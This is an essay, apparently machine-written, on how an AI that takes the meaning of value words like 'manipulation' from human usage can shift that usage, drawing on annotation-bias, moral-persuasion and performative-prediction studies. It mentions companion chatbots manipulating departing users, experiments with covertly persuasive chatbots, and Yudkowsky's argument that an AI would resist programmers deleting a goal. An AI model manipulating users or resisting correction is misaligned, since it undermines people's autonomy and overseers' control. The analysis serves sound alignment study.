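# Multiple equilibria and path dependence in how humans and AI systems settle the meaning of value words

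## How an AI can take the meaning of its value words from usage that it also influences

People who build AI systems use value words, such as "fair", "harm" and "manipulate", to state part of what those systems should pursue or avoid. Some designers cannot define such a word to their own satisfaction, so they tell the AI to follow whatever people mean by it. This instruction looks safe only if the AI doesn't influence how people use the word, and an AI that talks with millions of people may do so. It could then make any of several interpretations correct by adopting it. These possible outcomes are called multiple equilibria. Which one a society ends up with could depend on where it started, the order of events or luck, which is called path dependence.

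No study has yet run this whole process on a value word. Researchers have measured parts of it and proved results about simplified models, but the rest is inference by analogy.

### One instruction and its borderline cases

Suppose an AI must avoid "manipulation" as people use the word. Most cases are easy to classify. Inventing a deadline to get a signature is manipulation, and reading out a train timetable isn't. Truthful appeals to emotion are harder. Say a man tells the AI that he has put off a cancer screening for three years. The AI could give him the survival figures. It could also ask him to imagine telling his daughter that he had waited. Nothing in that request is false, but the AI would choose it because it would move him more than the figures. Some people would call that manipulation, and others would call it talking to him properly.

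Let x be the share of such borderline cases that people call manipulation. Researchers could measure x by showing a population a fixed set of truthful emotional appeals and counting how often people call them manipulation.

Philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about the screening remark, so they do not supply the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. If manipulation must be hidden, the remark is not manipulative, since the man can see what the AI is doing. If manipulation is trickery, much depends on whether the fear is out of proportion to the risk. If it is pressure, the remark may well count, because it makes refusing uncomfortable. The entry notes that graphic warnings about smoking do not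 seem obviously manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new. It adds that broadening the notion of reason to admit some appeals to emotion only brings back the question of which appeals are manipulative.

Ordinary people disagree too. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026), 295 crowdworkers rated 1,176 pairs, each made up of an emotional argument and a context. Five people rated each pair, and the researchers kept the three in each batch whose judgments agreed best with the others'. Even so, the rank correlation between raters on the various scales averaged only 0.285 to 0.390, where 1 would mean that they put the arguments in the same order. The raters judged whether an appeal was justified, which is related to whether it is manipulative but is a different question. Still, the study bears directly on x, because the overall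 verdict correlated most closely with whether raters found the appeal acceptable under social and cultural norms, which can change.

*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, shows a similar spread with the word itself. Some annotators gave total manipulation scores that ran from 0 to 120, and people within the same group had different scoring habits. Before comparing the annotators with an AI judge, the researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread. This is sensible for ranking dialogues, but it removes the difference between strict and lenient raters, which is much of what x is supposed to record.

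People don't share a view of how to define "manipulation", but they can easily agree on which cases fit a definition once somebody fixes it in advance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) sorted chatbots' replies to users who were saying goodbye into set categories such as "Emotional Neglect" and "FOMO" (fear of missing out). The two raters agreed almost perfectly, with reliability of at least 0.91 for every app. An average of 37.4% of replies across five companion apps counted as manipulative.

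### Why a designer would point to usage

A designer in this position can still mean something definite by the word if semantic externalism is right. This is the view in the philosophy of language that what a speaker's word refers to can depend on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) illustrates it with Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. An Earth speaker and her twin who know no chemistry could be in the same state of mind when they say "water" and still be talking about different liquids.

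Another of Putnam's examples is closer to the designer's problem. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. Putnam (1973) described this as a division of linguistic labour, in which a person can acquire a word without learning to recognise what it applies to, and relies on cooperation with speakers who can.

Tyler Burge extended the point from chemistry and trees to social norms. In his thought experiment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* retells, a man called Bert believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and Bert accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man in a community that uses "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well, a step that Notre Dame Philosophical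 Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* describes. There Bert would be using the word correctly. Bert himself is the same in both stories, but what he says differs because his community uses the word differently.

In deferential reference, a designer applies this to machines by fixing what an AI's goal word refers to by pointing to what people mean by it, instead of defining it. Whether a machine's outputs can refer in this way is a further question. Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that they can, and that externalism is the right way to explain how.

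An early proposal of this kind came from Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wanted an AI to pursue "Friendliness", roughly conduct that benefits people and does not harm them, without treating its current description of Friendliness as final. He reasoned that an AI with three goals it holds to be correct by definition would resist programmers who tried to delete one, because it would predict that its future self will achieve all three goals if it resists and only two if it doesn't. Under what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, the AI instead holds hypotheses about something outside itself, which its current description approximates. It treats the programmers' words as evidence about that thing, so their corrections give it useful information.

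In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. If the action is Friendly, a programmer will say so 80% of the time; if it isn't, a programmer will mistakenly say so 1% of the time. On hearing "this is Friendly", the AI should raise its confidence to 99.86%. The increase comes from the gap between 80% and 1%. Suppose instead that the AI's own past conduct has won the programmers over, so that they would say "Friendly" 80% of the time in either case. Hearing the word then gives the AI no information about the action, so its confidence should stay at 90%.

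Deferential reference can differ from Yudkowsky's view, in which the programmers' words are evidence of a fact that does not depend on what they say. If what people call manipulation determines what manipulation is, then an AI that has persuaded people to share its view of manipulation has changed the fact itself rather than corrupted the evidence for it. Yudkowsky warned that a carelessly built system would end up with goals that are "mere proxies for whichever events or signals can adjust" them, and an AI that lets current usage settle what its value words mean comes close to that description.

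Developers already use language of this kind. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that when it uses an ethical term without further specification, it generally means the term "to signify whatever it normally does when used in that context". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training. The constitution defers to usage only in part. It lists emotional appeals among the legitimate ways to change someone's mind, provided they are "accurate and relevant", so it already leans towards counting few borderline cases as manipulation. Anthropic also leaves open what ultimately makes an ethical claim true.

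Botanists can correct a layman about elms, and doctors corrected Bert about arthritis, but there is no profession that everyone defers to about manipulation. A speaker who relies on others for the meaning of "manipulation" therefore relies on the general population. Manipulation also differs from elms in that elms stay the same whatever people call them.

### The loop between the AI and its users

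Usage, from here on, means the pattern of cases to which a population applies a word and those to which it refuses it. An interpretation is a rule that says which cases fall under the word, as the AI applies it at a given time. The two can affect each other in a cycle of four steps:

1. The AI, or the people who train it, read current usage from ratings, conversations and published text.
2. The AI adopts an interpretation that fits what it read, for instance that three in ten borderline appeals are manipulation.
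3. It acts and speaks on that interpretation. It makes some emotional appeals and withholds others, and when a user asks whether his sister's letter was manipulative, it answers.
4. People's usage shifts in response, and the next reading picks up the shifted usage.

The reading is already error-prone. When Chen and Eger had two language models predict the human ratings, the correlations for overall justification were 0.312 and 0.350. Conversations can also be hard to interpret. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) classifies how users respond to a manipulative assistant. Some ask whether the AI is manipulating them, some only tell it to drop a certain framing, and some answer "okay" and move on. Only the first group plainly uses the word "manipulate". In Yudkowsky's worked example, silence counts as slight approval because programmers speak up more often about bad actions than about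 good ones. An AI that reasoned this way about emotional appeals would lower its estimate of x each time a tired user said "okay" and let one pass.

One person with odd views about manipulation will not change how everyone else uses the word, but an AI might. Anthropic observes that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that sets out to satisfy its programmer and therefore plans to rewire his brain, but the four steps also work for a system that follows usage in good faith and changes it by accident. The steps only work if the pointer tracks current usage. An AI tied to what people meant by "manipulation" in some fixed past year could still change the language, but its own goal would not change.

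Suppose an AI treats two in ten borderline appeals as manipulation and freely makes the others, and people get used to those appeals and come to call only two in ten manipulation. The AI's interpretation is then self-confirming, meaning that acting on it produces the usage that makes it correct. Now suppose the AI had instead treated eight in ten as manipulation, avoided them and warned people about them, and the same population had come to call eight in ten manipulation. That interpretation would also be self-confirming. Judged by usage, whichever of the two interpretations the AI adopted would be correct and the other would be wrong.

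A fixed point is a state that the loop leaves unchanged. Here x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 are fixed points, each with a matching interpretation by the AI. A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose a television drama about a cult makes people more suspicious and x rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If x falls back to 0.2 over the next rounds, that fixed point is stable. Now suppose x = 0.5 is also a fixed point, but an unstable one. At exactly 0.5, x stays where it is. If x starts at 0.51, the AI and its users influence each other until it reaches 0.8, and if it starts at 0.49, it falls to 0.2 in the same way.

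The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the loop reaches it. In this example, every starting share below 0.5 belongs to the basin of 0.2, and every share above it to the basin of 0.8. This makes the outcome path dependent. Suppose two countries have the same laws, the same habits and the same AI, but one has a scandal over tear-jerking charity appeals a month before the AI arrives, so it starts at 0.55 and the other at 0.45. Years later, when nobody remembers the scandal, people in the first country call eight in ten of these appeals manipulation, while people in the second call two in ten. If there were a single stable fixed point that attracted every starting share, both countries would have ended up at the same share despite the scandal. Equations are needed to work out whether real usage has one stable fixed point or several, which depends on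 how strongly people respond to the AI and how much of their usage is unaffected by it.

### What "the meaning changed" can report

If x falls from 0.5 to 0.2, someone will say that the meaning of "manipulation" has changed, which could mean at least three things. People may use the word more often, because AI has made manipulation a topic of conversation, but still apply it to the same cases. They may apply it to different cases, which is what a change in x over a fixed set of appeals measures. Or the word may now refer to something else. This has happened before, since "manipulation" once meant the skilful handling of things such as machines and only later became an accusation about the treatment of people.

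When people change which cases they apply a word to, the word's reference changes only on some theories of reference. If the majority's practice fixes what the word refers to, then the drop in x changed the reference, and people were right both before and after. On Putnam's account of "water", people on Earth who started to call the Twin Earth liquid "water" would be mistaken, as long as the word remained tied to the stuff in our own lakes. Someone who thinks that manipulation has a nature of its own, perhaps some hostile relation to a person's reasoning, can likewise say that a population at x = 0.2 has stopped noticing it. Burge's view allows for both outcomes. Thousands of patients could share Bert's error without changing what "arthritis" means, provided they would still accept the doctor's correction. If they stopped accepting it and doctors adopted their usage, the meaning would change.

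*Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr, 2023) describes disagreement about questions more basic than which theory to pick: what people alter when they revise a concept (the meaning of a word, what speakers mean by it, or the inferences it licenses), and whether anyone can change a concept at all, as opposed to replacing it with another. One of its cases is brain death. By the 1960s mechanical ventilators could keep some patients breathing who showed no significant brain activity, and doctors and families did not know whether to count them as dead. A new concept, "brain death", with its own rules, resolved the uncertainty. Similarly, people could coin a separate word for emotional appeals from machines, and x would then fall even if nobody had come to think better of the appeals.

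Two questions remain. What determines which fixed point a population and its AI reach? And does anything make one of those fixed points right, beyond the fact that people ended up there? Answering one question need not answer the other. A historian with perfect records could fully explain why one country settled at 0.2 and its neighbour at 0.8, and still not know which, if either, has the correct view of the man and his screening.

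## How an adopted interpretation comes to look correct

Suppose developers want to check their AI's interpretation of "manipulation" against how people use the word. They ask people to label a set of conversations and, to save effort, show them the AI's labels first. If people mostly accept those labels, the AI will score well almost whatever its interpretation is, even if nobody's view of manipulation changes. It would be more serious if people kept using the word the AI's way after the task. There is strong evidence that people accept an AI's labels, but the evidence that they keep to them afterwards is mixed and comes from neighbouring subjects such as moral judgment and political opinion.

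### Labels from people who saw the AI's labels first

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers make more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Workers decided which of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Basing decisions on data", applied to each quote. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help. Others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, shown as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from an AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

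The human workers' majority vote included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked when they worked without help, and 81–87% when they could see GPT-4's picks, with or without a note about the AI. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's picks rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as a developer might, using a measure called F1. For a single theme, F1 is twice the number of quotes that both GPT-4 and the human majority tagged, divided by the number GPT-4 tagged plus the number the majority tagged. It is 1 if they tagged exactly the same quotes and 0 if they had none in common. GPT-4's average was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so its score was higher only because the human labels were different.

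"Basing decisions on data" is the clearest case. Unaided workers found this theme in 4 quotes, and workers with a list of suggestions found it in 19. GPT-4's F1 on the theme was 0.36 against the first set of labels and 0.81 against the second. GPT-4 could have earned both scores by tagging the same 18 quotes. The unaided majority would then have tagged four of those and no others, which gives 2 × 4 / (18 + 4) = 0.36. The assisted majority would have tagged fifteen of them and four others, which gives 2 × 15 / (18 + 19) = 0.81. An analyst using the first set of labels would conclude that these New Yorkers rarely mentioned data as a reason for their vaccine decisions, but would count it among their more common personal motives if given the second set.

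GPT-4 applied the theme far more broadly than people did, but people adopted most of its reading once they saw it, which made that reading look accurate. A second model, Llama 3.1, produced labels that differed a good deal from GPT-4's, with an F1 of only 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as the truth. Against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions, Llama scored 0.79, the same as GPT-4 in the equivalent test and up from 0.44 against labels from people who had not seen them. Two conflicting interpretations therefore looked equally accurate when the people checking each one had seen it first.

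Developers would probably not notice, because the workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers than the workers who didn't, and people who see the same suggestions agree more with each other. Researchers usually take such agreement as a sign that labels are reliable.

The workers did not accept every suggestion. GPT-4's score on "Unmet community needs" rose only from 0.45 to 0.55. The workers were crowdworkers with no tie to the communities in question, and unaided people showed weak or at best moderate agreement on the task. Both models are now old. The experiment covered only one round, so nobody trained a new model on the assisted labels and used it to make fresh suggestions. Since each worker took part in only one condition, the results can't show whether someone who had accepted GPT-4's broad reading of a theme would still use it later without the list.

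Expertise and newer models may not reduce this effect much. A Russian-language news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for farms. They made four methodological choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss had decided which option each analyst's agent would favour, so without any influence the analysts should have matched their agents about half the time, but they did so 86% of the time. Analysts who already had a view changed it in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it favoured theirs. Afterwards, 52% regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, though the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened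 the agents' leanings, so ordinary use may have a weaker effect.

The agents had less influence on the last question, whether to expand the programme. Of the analysts whose agent recommended expansion, 54% supported it, compared with 36% of those whose agent advised against it. By then the analysts had their own results and a threshold to compare them with. People deciding whether an emotional appeal is manipulative have no such threshold, so their position may be more like the analysts' at the start of the task than at the end.

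### Moral judgments after talking with a chatbot

The AI's interpretation becomes correct, rather than just looking correct in a contaminated dataset, only if people change how they apply the word even when the AI is absent. Several experiments from 2026 tested for a similar change in moral judgments rather than in the use of value words.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the study most relevant to multiple outcomes, found that similar people's moral judgments could be moved in two directions. The researchers built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from whatever produces the best overall consequences. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged the dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged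 the dilemmas alone once more. The researchers used the answers to calculate how strongly each person leaned towards rules and, separately, towards consequences.

The two groups began with nearly identical scores. Right after the conversations, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences, both large effects by the usual conventions in psychology. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, though the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some reason to think that the change extended beyond the dilemmas. An increased leaning towards rules was associated with lower support for policies that people had not discussed with the chatbot, such as compulsory vaccination. An increased leaning towards consequences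 had no comparable effect.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found shifts that did not fade over two weeks, in a much smaller sample. On a nine-point scale, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back for the follow-up, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and were 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and were 4.67 two weeks later, but only 26 people contributed to that result. Ratings of acts paired with a neutral conversation did not change.

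The shift in ratings may be an artefact, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The control ratings can't be used to test this, because they started at an average of about 5.4 and had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. They also found no consistent change in how severely people wanted to punish the acts, so someone may come to call an act less wrong without treating the person who did it any differently.

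Both research teams had told their chatbots to take a side. An AI that follows usage in good faith would have no such instruction, so *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is closer to this case. In that study, 200 American adults considered real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. Three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been prompted not to recommend anything or advocate any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

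People who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). All three models moved people in almost the same direction. But the difference was gone by the next dilemma, which people handled without AI, and a typical session took less than half an hour. Rahman and colleagues also did not detect any convergence in people's rankings of values or in the advice they wrote.

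An AI without an agenda could drive the loop even if it has no lasting effect on people, provided developers collect ratings during a conversation or just after it. A shift that lasts ten minutes would still get into the data, and the next model would learn from it. This would be the same mechanism as in the labelling experiment, where what people record moves towards the AI, though what they think in its absence may not.

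### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The smallest effect came from the largest experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

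Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate. The same criticism applies to the moral experiments, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory works through 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that defends a doctrine.

It is less clear how far this applies to value words. An AI would usually apply its interpretation of "manipulation" in passing, by making some appeals and withholding others, which resembles the covert condition. But a user who asks whether his sister's letter was manipulative has raised the subject himself and wants an answer. That is more like the open conversation, except that the AI is applying a word to a case instead of arguing for a policy. Nobody has measured how often people ask such questions or how much the answers move them. Small effects could also add up to about 0.22 standard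 deviations after a year if attitudes kept moving at the covert rate, but eight weeks of data can't show whether they would keep moving, level off or drift back.

### AI vocabulary in unscripted speech

People seem to pick up some linguistic habits from AI and use them when no AI is involved. Written text is poor evidence for this, since a chatbot may have produced it. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied conversational podcasts on science and technology. They compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with about 11 million from after it, drawing equal numbers of episodes from each podcast, and tracked 20 words that language models overuse. Together, these words became roughly 23% more frequent, while their synonyms showed no significant change.

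The change varied by word. Use of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled. "Delve", the best-known example, rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but there were too few uses for the increase to be statistically significant. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Align" may have risen partly because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed, so Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI started the change, amplified it or coincided with it.

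A larger analysis, summarized in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), supports a causal link. In about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, the analysts found that the use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. They attributed the rise to ChatGPT using a synthetic control, an estimate of how often speakers would have used the words without it. The influence may not last, since "delve" has already become less common in medical abstracts.

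None of this shows that the cases a word covers have changed. Someone who now says "meticulous" where he used to say "careful" may still have the same opinion about whose work deserves the praise. To find such a change, researchers would have to compare people's verdicts on the same cases before and after exposure to an AI's interpretation. The podcast studies do make one step of the loop more plausible, by suggesting that what an AI says to its users can reach conversations it takes no part in.

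### A model of the whole loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of people and an AI that keep learning from each other. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, and in every round each makes a fresh, noisy measurement. The AI forms its estimate by pooling what the people believe, and the people hear that estimate and how confident the AI is in it. The people treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although much of it repeats their own opinions. The AI also mistakenly treats the people's beliefs as independent evidence.

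The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 takes the confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 discounts it tenfold. When a belief travels from the people to the AI and back again, the round trip multiplies the confidence behind it by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this product is less than 1, the echo dies away and everyone eventually arrives at the true number. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the confidence people gain from real measurements grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. The errors of the first few rounds then outweigh everything people observe later, and Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then has zero probability of converging on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is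 enough to push the product above 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Since the early errors are random, a second group with the same trust and the same true number would settle on a different wrong answer.

A large population doesn't automatically raise the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. Also, nobody in the model ever notices the double-counting. People who check facts for themselves, or an AI with sources of knowledge other than its users, would pull the group back towards the truth.

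Applying the model to a value word takes some care, because people in the model estimate a number that doesn't depend on their beliefs. If manipulation has a nature independent of how people use the word, the model carries over fairly directly. People's own reactions to cases are the measurements, and a population with too much mutual trust ends up confidently wrong. But if usage settles what the word covers, whatever the group converged on would be correct, and accidents in the first few rounds would explain why.

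Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to represent people. Each held an opinion on a topic from a debating forum, such as whether population decline benefits future generations. Another copy acted as a trusted authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, after which the others revised their views. On all four topics the opinions converged, ending close to 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 were opposite extremes. The loop can therefore produce convergence outside the mathematical model. But the participants were copies of one model with instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they had no way to learn anything new about the topic. Humans might be much harder to bring into agreement.

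The same researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 users over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend on that measure bent downwards at all three of the site's switches to a newer model version for which they had data. They also followed the most active users individually, using six versions of the analysis. All six estimates pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

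Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, any of which could change what people write to it. The measure also records which subjects people raise, so a population could discuss fewer moral subjects and still disagree as much as ever about which appeals are manipulative.

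### Courts and the expectation of privacy

American lawyers have worried for decades about a similar loop involving judges. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), whether police surveillance counts as a search has depended largely on whether it intrudes on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Critics call this test circular, because people may expect whatever privacy the courts protect. If the Supreme Court let the police read the phone of anyone they arrested, people would stop expecting privacy in their phones, and the ruling would then satisfy the Court's own test. The opposite ruling would raise people's expectations and be equally self-confirming.

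Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow court rulings. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they have arrested. The decision surprised many people and made national news. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans shortly before it, shortly after it, and again one and two years later. Just after the decision, the roughly 40% of people who had heard of it expected slightly more privacy in their phones, but others did not. Expectations had returned to their original level a year later and were still there after two years.

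On this evidence, the legal loop is too weak to make rulings correct. People evidently get their sense of what is private from sources other than the Supreme Court, perhaps from their own phone habits and the behavior of people around them. An AI might have more influence than a court, because it repeats its interpretation every time someone asks, while most people hear about a ruling once at best. But *Riley* also shows that results depend heavily on the length of the follow-up. The moral-judgment experiments tracked people for at most two weeks after they talked with a chatbot, so they can't show whether the change lasts or disappears within a year.

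## When the loop has one fixed point and when it has several

The response curve determines whether two countries that start with different views of emotional appeals end up with the same view. If people call a share x of borderline appeals manipulation in one round, the curve gives the share x′ that they will call manipulation in the next. Fixed points are where the curve crosses the diagonal x′ = x.

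A share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal at least once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace this argument to three economists of the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who asked whether a published forecast could come true even though publishing it changes what people do. The argument doesn't rule out the curve meeting the diagonal three times.

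### Why weak influence gives a single fixed point

The study of predictions that change the thing they predict is called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks an applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that people generate while a model with settings θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if

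θ* = the θ with the lowest expected error on D(θ*).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining would return the same model. A self-confirming interpretation of "manipulation" is stable in this sense. Developers could check for stability by collecting fresh ratings, fitting a new model and seeing whether it differs from the old one. But an AI at 0.2 and an AI at 0.8 could both pass this check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never give a reason to change the model.

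Weak influence leaves only one stable point because it shrinks the gap between any two populations. If the gap at least halves in each round, populations that start at 0.2 and 0.8 are at most 0.3 apart after one round. The points 0.2 and 0.8 therefore cannot both be fixed, because populations at fixed points do not move and the gap would stay at 0.6. The same reasoning applies to any two points and any factor below 1. Mathematicians call a map that shrinks every gap in this way a contraction.

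Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining is a contraction if a product of three terms is below 1:

The ratio is how far the data move when the model moves, times how much the slope of the error changes when the data move, divided by how sharply the error curves upward around the best fit.

Retraining then approaches the same stable point wherever it starts, and each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least this factor. If the AI estimates a single share and developers fit it by squared error, the last two terms are both 2 and cancel. The condition is then that influence strength, β, is below 1, meaning that usage moves by less than one unit when the AI's interpretation moves by one.

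The condition is harder to meet when several AI systems learn from the same public. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) put each system's effect on the other systems' next versions into a matrix and proved that joint retraining has a unique stable point if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the network amplifies a shift in the long run. Suppose that, for each unit it shifts, each of two companies' AIs moves its own next version by 0.5 and the other company's by 0.6. Either AI would meet the condition alone. But when both shift by one unit, each next version can move by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so a unique stable point is no longer guaranteed.

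Without the guarantee, there may be one fixed point or several, and retraining may never settle. It can also be hard to find out which case holds. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that just above the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. That result concerns models with many settings. With a single share x, anyone who knows the response curve can read the fixed points off a graph.

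### A stable signal under strong influence

In a linear model, an AI with an influence strength of 0.9 is not close to taking over the meaning of the word, although the contraction condition might suggest that it is. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that what people do next equals α times a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the AI, plus β times the AI's current prediction. Hardt's example is a video platform, where watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the watch time the platform predicted.

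Fitting a model by squared error returns the average of the data. The next model is therefore

next model = α × stable signal + β × current model.

At a fixed point the next model equals the current one. Moving the β term to the left gives (1 − β) × model = α × stable signal, so the fixed point is

α / (1 − β) × stable signal.

Now let α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, so that nine tenths of what people say about emotional appeals comes from the AI. The fixed point is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 times the stable signal. If people would call half of the borderline appeals manipulation without the AI's influence, the loop converges to 0.5 regardless of the AI's starting estimate.

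Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.9, so the distance halves in about 6.6 rounds. An AI that starts at 0.8 is at 0.77 after one round, about 0.64 after seven and 0.53 after 22. Halving the distance takes a little over a year if each round lasts two months, and about two decades if each lasts three years. With β = 0.99 and α = 0.01, it takes about 69 rounds. Over any period that a researcher could observe, such a loop would be hard to distinguish from one in which the starting point has a permanent effect.

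A straight line can't cross the diagonal twice, so a linear loop has one fixed point or none, unless it coincides with the diagonal, in which case every point is fixed. A loop with one fixed point can still distort usage, because α and β need not add up to 1 and may differ between cases. Suppose the stable signal contributes 0.05 both to the share of people who object to a charity's sad photographs and to the share who object to a doctor's remark about a patient's daughter. If the AI has an influence of 0.9 on the first verdict and 0.5 on the second, the shares end at 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 and 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. Neither share depends on where the loop started, but the difference between them comes entirely from the AI's influence.

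When β is above 1, plain retraining moves the model away from the fixed point, and negative influence can make it overshoot. Hardt shows that positive influence of any strength becomes manageable if developers rescale the model to a standard size after each round. Rescaling keeps only the model's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its scores. An AI that scores three appeals 1, 2 and 3 for manipulativeness has the same direction as one that scores them 2, 4 and 6.

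With this normalization, any positive stable signal sets the final direction. Let φ be the angle between the AI's scores and the stable signal. Hardt proved that each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most

β / (α + β),

which is below 1 whenever α is positive. With α = 1 and β = 9 the factor is 0.9. An AI whose scores begin at a right angle to the signal, and so have nothing in common with it, is within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds.

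However, an AI that starts with exactly the opposite of the stable signal can stay there, although the slightest deviation moves it away. The proof also assumes that the AI amplifies every pattern of scores equally. The guarantee no longer holds if the AI amplifies some other pattern by more than α + β, perhaps because users find one theory of manipulation unusually catchy.

A more basic limitation for value words is that normalization preserves the ranking of cases from least to most manipulative but doesn't settle where manipulation begins. Two populations could agree that the remark about the daughter is worse than the survival figures and milder than an invented deadline, yet disagree about whether it is manipulation. The share x depends on this cut-off, so the normalized result leaves open much of what the loop has to settle.

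### How much fresh usage is enough

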